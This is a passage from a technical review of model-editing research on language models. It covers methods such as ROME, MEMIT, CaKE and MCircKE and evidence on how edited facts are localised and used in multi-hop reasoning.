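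In GPT-2 XL, a search for single directions found patches of this kind that changed the answer for the Eiffel Tower to "Rome". The effect disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero, and patching the layer's whole activity had almost no effect. The same study found that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble such a patch. These directions should exist in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, which would explain why ROME works in so many layers. An edit is meant to change the model, so it can use a new route, but its success does not show that the old fact took the same route.

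In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined truthfulness rather than factual recall. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model as the place where it represents truthfulness. With the original editing method, changing these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while changing random heads usually did little. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads worked about as well as the identified ones, and both worked about as well as all the heads together. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough. A location can therefore do better than random ones because the editing method suits it, and not because the behaviour is there.

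Some of the disagreement between tracing and editing may also arise because tracing results change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. If the result moves by up to eight layers when the wording changes, it can't be a good guide to the best layer for an edit. These are only a few examples, but they are consistent with the differences between wordings that Chen and colleagues found for knowledge neurons.

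The relationship between tracing and edit success also differs between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had declined. These correlations compare whole layers, as Meng and colleagues did, so even the high one does not contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts.

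### What changes with the edited sentence

A successful edit could still be informative if the new fact behaved like the old one. Niu and colleagues tested this in two ways. If an edit changes Canada's capital to Rome, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field of work to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist.

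| Model | Edited relation | Success on edited prompt | Test | Success on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | Synonym | 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | City is capital of | 96.37% | Symmetry | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Country has capital | 99.79% | Symmetry | 25.17% |
| Llama 2 7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonym | 58.36% |
| Llama 2 7B | City is capital of | 100% | Symmetry | 33.40% |
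| Llama 2 7B | Country has capital | 100% | Symmetry | 33.64% |

ROME's formula predicts the poor results on symmetry, because the edit is tied to the key for "Canada" and a prompt that begins with "Rome" produces a different key. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that edits work in only one direction. The test is also a little harsh, because Rome is still the capital of Italy after the edit, and GPT-2 XL answered "Italy". It would help to know how often the unedited models get both directions right, since they may also recall the original fact better in one direction.

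The synonym test is more damaging. Anaxagoras is the subject in both prompts, so the edited layer should produce nearly the same vector for both. The vector makes the model output "linguistics" but leads to "linguist" only about half the time, which suggests that it promotes a word more than it changes what the model represents about Anaxagoras. Niu and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL to change the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. When the prompt mentioned "tooth pain" instead, the model still produced "dentist", possibly because the new wording of the subject didn't match the key.

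Niu and colleagues use these tests as evidence that MLP neurons store patterns of word use. I think the tests support the narrower conclusion that ROME writes such a pattern, since the original fact might have been more flexible than its replacement. Niu and colleagues also disagree with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people control it, and blame the poor results on editing only MLP weights.

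The original fact often also seems to survive the edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that many edits depend on. They used 3,000 edits to train a mask, which is a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, and tested it on 1,700 others. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, one mask covering 10% of the matrix made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of unseen cases. In 77%, the model's top prediction was the same as before the edit. Setting those positions to zero before editing reduced the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%.

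Holmov and colleagues argue that the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal to the residual stream, and attention heads in later layers read this signal at the expense of the original information. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the false answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas it had given the true ones only 0.045 before the edits. They suggest that the strong signal also explains why edits often fail to carry over to related facts. The mask doesn't show where the original answer comes from. It could come from the remaining weights of the edited layer, which ROME adds to without erasing, or from other layers.

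### Using an edit to find parts of a circuit

In *Circuit-Diff*, published in September, Friedman and Song (2026) compare attribution graphs from before and after an edit and look for the features that changed. They don't infer a fact's location from where an edit works.

Their main example moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The prompt says that the tower "is located in the city of". The method has five steps:

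1. Use MEMIT to change the MLP weights in layers 3 to 10, so that the model answers "Rome".
2. Make one graph that traces "Paris" in the original model and another that traces "Rome" in the edited model. Both use the same cross-layer transcoder, trained on the original model, so that a feature means the same thing in each graph.
3. Compare each feature's activity at each token.
4. Discard features whose activity changed no more than a control threshold.
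5. Rank the rest by how much their activity and their influence on the answer changed.

If a feature's activity is a before the edit and b after it, the third step calculates

δ = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A feature that goes from 4 to 6 has a δ of 0.33. One that goes from 4 to 0 has a δ of −1 and counts as disappeared. One that goes from 0 to 3 has a δ of 1 and counts as appeared. The ranking multiplies the size of δ by the size of the change in influence.

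The control threshold is the 99th percentile of changes on prompts about other subjects with the same relation and the old answer, such as other landmarks in Paris. The edit should leave these prompts alone, so changes there give an idea of its side effects. Without the threshold, features that had appeared made up 94.4% of the edited graph across 500 edits, and features that had disappeared made up 27.2% of the original. When only features above the threshold were counted, increases made up 14.0% of the edited graph and decreases 3.2% of the original.

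In the Paris example, the features that disappeared were mostly at the last token in layers 15 to 25. The highest-ranked one promotes French word fragments and responds to text about the Grand Palais in Paris. Another responds to the Louvre. The features that appeared were concentrated at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7 to 10, with a second group at the end of the prompt in late layers. They include features for Italy, Caesar and the legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes.

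Friedman and Song see this as evidence that the method finds knowledge surrounding the two cities and not just their names. But the top 15 features that disappeared also include some whose strongest examples are about Java, Philadelphia and Jerusalem, so part of the change seems to concern places in general. The second-ranked feature that appeared has no clear meaning and was among the top features in 12 of the 25 edits they examined, most of which have nothing to do with Rome. It is at the subject's last token, in a layer that MEMIT changes, and probably reflects the editing itself. Friedman and Song recommend discounting features that recur across unrelated edits.

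To test the selected features, they patched them in the original model for 24 edits. They set the appeared features to a multiple of their activity in the edited model to see if this raised the new answer's logit, and set the disappeared features to zero or a negative multiple to see if this lowered the old answer's logit. For comparison, they patched the same number of features taken from a ranking of the whole graph by influence on the answer. The table shows the change in centred logits (a word's logit minus the average over the vocabulary) when they patched the top 5% together.

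| Features eligible | New answer, Circuit-Diff | New answer, influence ranking | Old answer, Circuit-Diff | Old answer, influence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that appeared or disappeared | +9.98 | +5.90 | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Only those above the threshold | +8.16 | +4.94 | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The changes are large partly because the researchers used multipliers of up to 8 in either direction and reported the best setting for each set of features. The influence ranking had the same advantage, so the comparison is still fair. Circuit-Diff was clearly better than the influence ranking at finding features that raise the new answer. It was no better at finding features that suppress the old one, performing about equally without the threshold and worse with it.

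That difference limits what the method can reveal about the original fact. The features that appeared show how the edited model arrives at "Rome", partly through a signal that MEMIT added. Only the features that disappeared bear on how the model originally recalled "Paris", and a researcher could find equally effective ones by ranking the features in the original graph, without editing the model.

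The edit also makes the graph less reliable. The replacement score measures the share of influence that the graph can trace back to the prompt. In 20 trials, the median score fell by about 0.3 on the edited fact and its paraphrases but hardly changed on prompts about other subjects. The more lenient completeness score fell by only about 0.06. In the Rome example, the edited graph had a replacement score of 0.49, so about half of the influence on the answer came from error nodes. Further training of the transcoder on the edited model recovered very little, but that training used general Wikipedia text, on which a single edit makes almost no difference.

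The loss occurs because the transcoder estimates the MLP's output from its input alone. In layer 3, the first layer that MEMIT changes, that input is exactly the same as before the edit. The transcoder therefore gives the same estimate, and everything the edit adds to that layer's output goes into the error node. The graph can show later features responding to the edit, but not the edit itself. A graph of neurons would show the edit, because ROME and MEMIT alter the neurons' output vectors, which would change the weights on the edges leaving those neurons.

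## Using an edited fact in a second step of reasoning

Suppose a researcher edits a language model so that it calls the American baseball player Eddie Mathews a citizen of the United Kingdom. The model then gives the new answer when someone asks about his citizenship. But *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model may still complete "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is" with "Washington, D.C."

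The model presumably stores the fact that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, so it has both facts it needs, but it fails to use the new one to reach the other. This test is harder than the paraphrases and synonyms in the previous section because the edit never trained the model to output "London".

An edited model can make errors other than giving the old answer. When Yao and colleagues compared edited models on this question, the one edited with MEMIT answered "Moscow". A model edited with AlphaEdit, a related method that restricts the weight change to protect other facts, answered "Birmingham".

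*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) is the standard benchmark for this problem. Each test case has a chain of two to four facts, at least one of which the researcher edits, and a question about the end of the chain. For edits that reflect real changes in the world, most methods gave GPT-J nearly perfect accuracy on the edited facts, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell well below that of the unedited model. Accuracy rose again when the model wrote out its reasoning. Asking for the answer directly is the more revealing test, because writing down an intermediate answer such as "United Kingdom" leaves only an ordinary question about one fact.

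### When the bridge entity arrives too late

Unedited models often fail at such questions too. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this with 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed prompts that the model could answer correctly without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", since it might be guessing or using a direct association. They then compared prompts that the model completed correctly with prompts that it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

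To find where the model works out each name, they inserted states from the prompt into a second prompt that makes the model name and describe an entity. Hochman and colleagues used the same technique on their layer paths. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The layer listed is the average first layer where the name could be read.

| Name and position | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
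|---|---|---|
| John Lennon, at "Imagine" | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 |
| John Lennon, at the final "is" | 37%, layer 14.3 | 25%, layer 15.3 |
| Yoko Ono, at the final "is" | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers resolve the bridge entity at the end of its description, middle layers carry it to the last position, and later layers complete the second step there. If Lennon's name reaches the last position only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the information about his wife.

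The delay does not appear in Llama 2 13B or Pythia 6.9B, where the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. The order of the last two stages is also uncertain. In three of the six models, including Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable at the last position earlier, on average, than the bridge entity did. These averages come from different sets of prompts, but they are consistent with a shorter route in which attention heads extract "Yoko Ono" directly from the state at "Imagine", much as they extract the answer in one-step recall.

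The researchers tested their explanation with back-patching. They took the state at one position in a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the model again from there. This gives the model another chance to use its early layers. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. But they counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs. Some successes may be luck, and running the same size of search with unrelated states would show how many.

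### Two ways for the second step to fail

Yunzhi Yao, who also led the 2024 study of knowledge circuits, and the other researchers behind CaKE describe the process as a circuit with three phases:

1. The model works out the bridge entity at the end of its description.
2. Attention carries the bridge entity and the second relation to the last position.
3. Later layers combine the two there and produce the answer.

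They tested the third phase by patching. On the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", replacing France with China at the last position should give "Renminbi", and replacing the currency relation with the capital relation should give "Paris". In Llama 3 8B Instruct, this worked for 85.35% of entities and 56.20% of relations. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the figures were 97.29% and 55.40%.

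The model therefore seems to look up the answer using whichever entity is at the last position. The evidence about relations is weaker, because the patched relation failed to determine the answer in nearly half of cases. The model may also read the relation from earlier words or represent it at several layers. This "circuit" is a sequence of stages at particular positions. Unlike the circuits in earlier sections, it doesn't specify which neurons and heads carry out each stage, so nobody can calculate its faithfulness.

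Yao and colleagues then looked at questions that the model got wrong even though it had learned both facts. They called a failure inconsistent if the model could complete the same second step when the question described the bridge entity differently, and incorrect if the model failed with every description. In Llama 3, the bridge entity was readable at the last position for 67.8% of correct answers, 59.8% of inconsistent failures and 17.7% of incorrect ones.

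They conclude that in incorrect cases the entity usually fails to reach the last position, which they call propagation failure. In inconsistent cases the entity arrives, but its signal is too weak to trigger the second step. In support of this distinction, copying the state from the end of the description to the last position helped more with incorrect cases, while back-patching helped more with inconsistent ones.

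The method shows whether the model can name the entity, not how strongly the model represents it, so the weakness of the signal is an inference. In Llama 3, the inconsistent cases can't be explained by the entity becoming readable too late, because it became readable earlier in those cases (layer 9.8 on average) than in cases with correct answers (layer 13.2).

### Edits that take effect at only one depth

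If a model retrieves the two facts in different layers, an edit to one layer may not affect the step that uses the edited fact. ROME changes an early MLP layer, and its edit takes effect when that layer receives the subject's usual pattern of activity. Suppose someone edits the capital of the United States and then asks for the capital of Eddie Mathews's country. The question doesn't name the United States, and the model may identify the country only after the edited layer, in which case the edit has no effect.

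The editing method WISE has the opposite problem, because it stores edits in a late layer. By then, the model may already have used the old version of the first fact. Yao and colleagues edited different facts in multi-hop questions and compared the two methods' accuracy in each case.

| Model and edited fact | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, first fact | 16.7% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3, second fact | 7.8% | 67.4% |
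| Qwen2.5, first fact | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, second fact | 8.3% | 33.6% |

Each method did better on the step where the explanation predicts it should. But when the first fact was edited, ROME still failed on more than 80% of questions, even though the subject's name was in the prompt and the edit should have taken effect. Depth therefore explains only some of the failures.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tried ROME at different depths and found two further problems. Edits in later layers generalised much less well, and edited models tended to give the new fact as the answer even when the question asked for something else. Making redundant edits instead of a single one raised accuracy on two-hop questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it, but did some damage to other facts and to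 the fluency of the text.

Another method, IFMET, edits both early and late layers. Zhang, Li and colleagues built its multi-hop edit prompts from the MQuAKE benchmark's own facts (*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, 2024). When Yao and colleagues reimplemented IFMET, it scored 23.2% on the multi-hop questions of MQuAKE-CF, the part of the benchmark with invented changes, compared with 17.6% for ROME.

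### Training a model to use the new fact

CaKE, short for Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing, uses training texts designed around the three phases. If the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan, the texts are of three kinds:

- Plain statements of the new fact in several wordings.
- Puzzles in which the model must identify the person before recalling the fact. For example, three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green.
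- Puzzles in which the model must use the fact to find something else. For example, a book discusses Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to say which page mentions the person's country.

The second kind should make the fact available in later layers, and the third should teach the model to pass the result on. The puzzles are about clothes and page numbers, which are unrelated to the test questions, so they do not reveal the answers.

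The model learns from these texts through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

W_new = W + (α/r) BA

Here B has only r columns and A only r rows, so the correction has far fewer numbers than W, and α sets its size. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on MQuAKE-CF:

| Method | Single facts | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
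| No edit | 79.0% | 27.0% |
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| LoRA on the facts alone | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% |

CaKE's large improvement is weak evidence for the circuit. The circuit guided the choice of puzzles, but the training could change MLP weights in every layer. CaKE also trained on more varied texts than the LoRA baseline. To attribute the improvement to the circuit, one would have to compare these puzzles with the same number of exercises not designed around it.

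### A fact the model can state but not read

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) showed that the overall score also mixes two kinds of question. If the edit changes the last fact in the chain, the correct answer is the word that the edit trained the model to say. If it changes an earlier fact, as in the Mathews example, the new fact supplies only the bridge entity.

Most of the benchmark's questions about two facts are of the easier kind. They made up 241 of the 300 cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5 7B, and models given ordinary fine-tuning on the fact and six paraphrases answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly. On 213 questions where the edit changed the bridge entity, models were right about 30% of the time after fine-tuning and 27% to 34% of the time after CaKE, depending on the model. The unedited models answered 51% to 54% of the same questions correctly when they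 concerned the original facts. CaKE's puzzles therefore seem to help little with the kind of question that motivated them.

To find out what was going wrong, Shi took the unedited model's internal state after it read a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". Inserting this state at the end of the bridge entity's description raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The second step evidently still works if it receives the new entity in the right form.

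Fine-tuning had barely changed what the model represented at that position. In layer 24 of 28, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one for 23% of questions before the edit, 38% after fine-tuning and 37% after CaKE. Shi concludes that fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" but does not give the layers that carry out the next step a representation of "this person's country" that resembles Japan.

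Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss to correct this:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Eddie Mathews", and e is the unedited model's state after reading about the new country. Another term keeps the states for other people's countries unchanged. With this method, the models answered 62% to 71% of the 213 questions correctly, more than with their original facts. The training phrases resemble those in the test questions, which may have helped, although the model generates them without seeing the questions.

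This patching result is the clearest evidence that storing a fact differs from being able to use it. The patch repairs the second step without changing any weights, and the comparison with control entities shows that the improvement depends on inserting the correct entity.

### Updating only the modules in a circuit

CaKE uses a circuit to design training data. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, instead use one to decide which weights to train. Their method, MCircKE, has four steps:

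1. Combine the original facts of a test case into one prompt, such as one that asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, Portugal.
2. Write a matching prompt about another person, such as Lionel Messi.
3. Score every edge with EAP-IG and keep the highest-scoring ones, 4,000 in the case of GPT-2 Large.
4. Train LoRA corrections on the edited fact, but only in the modules that these edges connect.

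A module is an attention head's query, key, value or output matrix, or an MLP layer. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. MCircKE needs no practice puzzles. The table shows accuracy on multi-hop questions.

| Model | MCircKE | CaKE | ROME | LoRA, no circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.4% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 24.1% |
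| GPT-2 XL | 49.0% | 40.5% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-J | 59.3% | 56.3% | 23.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.2% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 31.2% |

MCircKE did best on all four models, but its lead over CaKE on GPT-J was only three points. On GPT-2 Large, nearly all of its lead came from shorter chains. It scored 67.9% on two-hop questions, compared with CaKE's 37.0%, but the two methods were almost equal on four-hop questions, at 41.5% and 40.4%.

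The baseline scores also vary a lot between studies. On the same version of the benchmark, Yao and colleagues reported 8.8% for ROME and 63.05% for CaKE in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, while Zhao and colleagues reported a higher score for ROME than for CaKE. With differences this large, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better.

The comparison with other sets of modules bears more directly on the circuit. Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 cases with four choices of what to update:

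| Part trained | Single facts | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| MCircKE's circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLP layers only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| The same number of random edges | 26.4% | 15.1% |

Training only the MLP layers taught the model the single facts almost as well as training everything, but the model did much worse on multi-hop questions. This suggests that changes to attention help a model use a new fact. The random edges are a less useful comparison, because a model that learns only a quarter of the edited facts is unlikely to reason well with them.

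The random result is also puzzling. Zhao and colleagues give the number of edges in their circuits but not the share of modules that these edges connect. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads and 36 MLP layers, which makes 2,916 modules, counting four per head. Counting edges as Ou and colleagues did for GPT-2 medium gives about 811,000, so a circuit of 4,000 edges contains 0.5% of them. But each edge connects two modules, so if the random edges were drawn evenly from the whole graph, they would reach roughly three quarters of the modules, including nearly all the MLP layers. Training those modules should then teach the model single facts about as well as training the MLP layers alone, yet it did far worse. The random edges may have been selected or applied differently. Even so, a circuit with very few edges can include a large part of the model's weights.

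### Whether a better edit confirms the circuit

MCircKE also has information that the other methods lack, because its search prompt contains the same chain of relations as the test question. For an edit to Mathews's citizenship, it would search for modules that matter when the model goes from a person to a country to its capital, and the test question would then be about the capital. Someone editing a model in practice wouldn't know whether users will ask about the capital, the currency or the head of state.

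The search uses the original facts, so it doesn't reveal the new answer. The advantage may also be small, because Zhao and colleagues found that circuits from 200 cases overlapped much more than random sets of the same size, so a search with another chain might select many of the same modules. One could check this directly by finding the circuit with a question about currency and then testing the edited model on capitals.

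Even if MCircKE passed that check, this would not show that the model normally uses the circuit to answer. EAP-IG scores depend partly on gradients, so the method tends to select places where a small change has a large effect on the answer. Such places are good for training whether or not they make up the whole of the original computation. The better controls would be random sets with the same mix of layers and component types as the circuit. They are needed because Wang and Veitch found, for truthfulness, that random heads worked about as well as the identified ones.

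The choice of location can still matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) trained components chosen by different localisation methods and found that the resulting edits differed greatly in robustness. Robustness is therefore a more informative measure than initial success, but it still compares places to intervene.

Zhao and colleagues also have evidence about the circuit that does not depend on editing. They restored one attention head at a time in a run on the prompt about the other person and measured how far this recovered the bridge entity or the final answer. Of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 14 mainly affected the bridge entity, 9 mainly affected the final answer, and 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the first group and 31 for the second, which fits a two-step process in which many heads contribute to both steps. But they measured the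 effect on the bridge entity with a separate question about the first fact alone, and the heads that help produce "Portugal" there may not be the ones that supply it inside the longer question.

After edits to the first fact, the new bridge entity's median rank in the vocabulary at the final layer also improved from 1,072 to 34, so the edited model does promote the right word. According to Shi's results, a model can promote a word without representing the entity in a form the next step can use.

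### Shortcuts past the knowledge neurons

A model may also answer a two-hop question without using the first fact. If "Eddie Mathews" and "Washington" are directly associated in its weights, editing his citizenship leaves that association in place. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute about 20% of multi-hop editing failures to such shortcuts. These failures were more common when the first and last entities of the chain often appeared together in text.

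A model that seems to take a shortcut may instead have guessed the missing step. For example, a model that names the right capital when the prompt mentions only the Eiffel Tower may have inferred that the question is about the tower's country. Yao and colleagues edited the first fact in cases that looked like shortcuts, and the model gave the updated final answer in about 65% of them, so in those cases it must have used the bridge entity (such as the country in the example above).

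Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, looked for shortcuts in the activity of neurons. One of their two-hop questions was who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice, a car. The bridge entity is General Motors and the answer is Mary Barra. They used single-fact questions to find the knowledge neurons for each fact, then measured those neurons' average activity during the two-hop question. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, activity was 8% to 13% lower than during the single-fact questions.

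The researchers counted a correct answer as a shortcut if the neurons for either fact were much less active than usual. By this definition, 28% to 44% of correct answers were shortcuts. In most of these, the neurons for the second fact were active but those for the first were not. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, the share fell to between 2% and 11%.

The definition assumes that the model uses the same neurons for a fact in every context. Chen, Cao and colleagues' work on different wordings gives good reasons to doubt this. Low activity in those neurons could mean that the model did not use the fact, or that it recalled the fact through other neurons.

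Interventions give better evidence that the neurons matter. Setting the neurons for both facts to zero made 64% to 92% of correct answers wrong, compared with 4% to 26% for random neurons. Increasing their activity corrected 31% to 38% of wrong answers, compared with 1% to 18% for random neurons. But the neurons for the second fact promote "Mary Barra" directly, so changing them should affect the answer however the model arrives at it.

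Setting only the neurons for the first fact to zero is a better test of two-step recall. This made 32% to 38% of correct answers wrong. The other 62% to 68% stayed correct, a larger share than the researchers classed as shortcuts. In those cases, the model may have used a shortcut, a backup or different neurons for the first fact. Telling these apart would require tracing the bridge entity through the attention heads, which the study did not do.

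### The same neurons in English and Italian

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, did trace neurons and attention heads together. They studied questions that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answers correctly in one language but not in another. In English, it gives Washington as the capital of the actor Anna Faris's country. In Italian, it answers "Toronto", apparently by way of Canada. (Toronto is not Canada's capital, so the second step seems to have gone wrong as well.)

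The researchers used gradients to estimate which neurons and heads affect the answer, then worked backwards through the components that influence them. For each important head, they also identified the word it attends to most and traced what causes that attention. The attribution graphs for the Dallas question leave out what causes heads to attend to particular words.

Many of the same neurons were important across languages. One neuron in layer 24 responds to text about Washington, D.C. in English and Italian, and one in layer 21 represents the United States. Of the ten most important attention heads, 70% were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model stores the facts in shared neurons and that the errors occur because attention heads fail to route information to the right neurons.

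Interventions on these neurons and heads suggest that they matter. Ablating 50 of the neurons or 40 of the heads removed nearly all the model's accuracy, while ablating random ones had little effect. After a full ablation, restoring 500 neurons from the circuit for "Washington" brought accuracy back to over 60%. On the Italian question, multiplying the neurons for America by 10 and those for Canada by −10 changed the answer to "Washington".

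None of this shows that the heads cause the Italian error. The intervention sets the neurons directly, so it would work equally well if the heads were routing information correctly and the model had recalled the wrong country. Copying the heads' attention patterns from the English run into the Italian one would be a better test, although the different word order would make this difficult.

Sun and colleagues instead tried to repair the heads by fine-tuning the 40 most important ones on 2,000 Japanese examples, which raised average accuracy across eight languages from 15.34% to 18.64%. Fine-tuning the 100 least important heads raised it to 17.58%, about two thirds of that gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right heads. Fine-tuning the 40 heads also raised accuracy in English, where the routing was supposed to work already, by 4.39 points, more than in any other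 language except Japanese.
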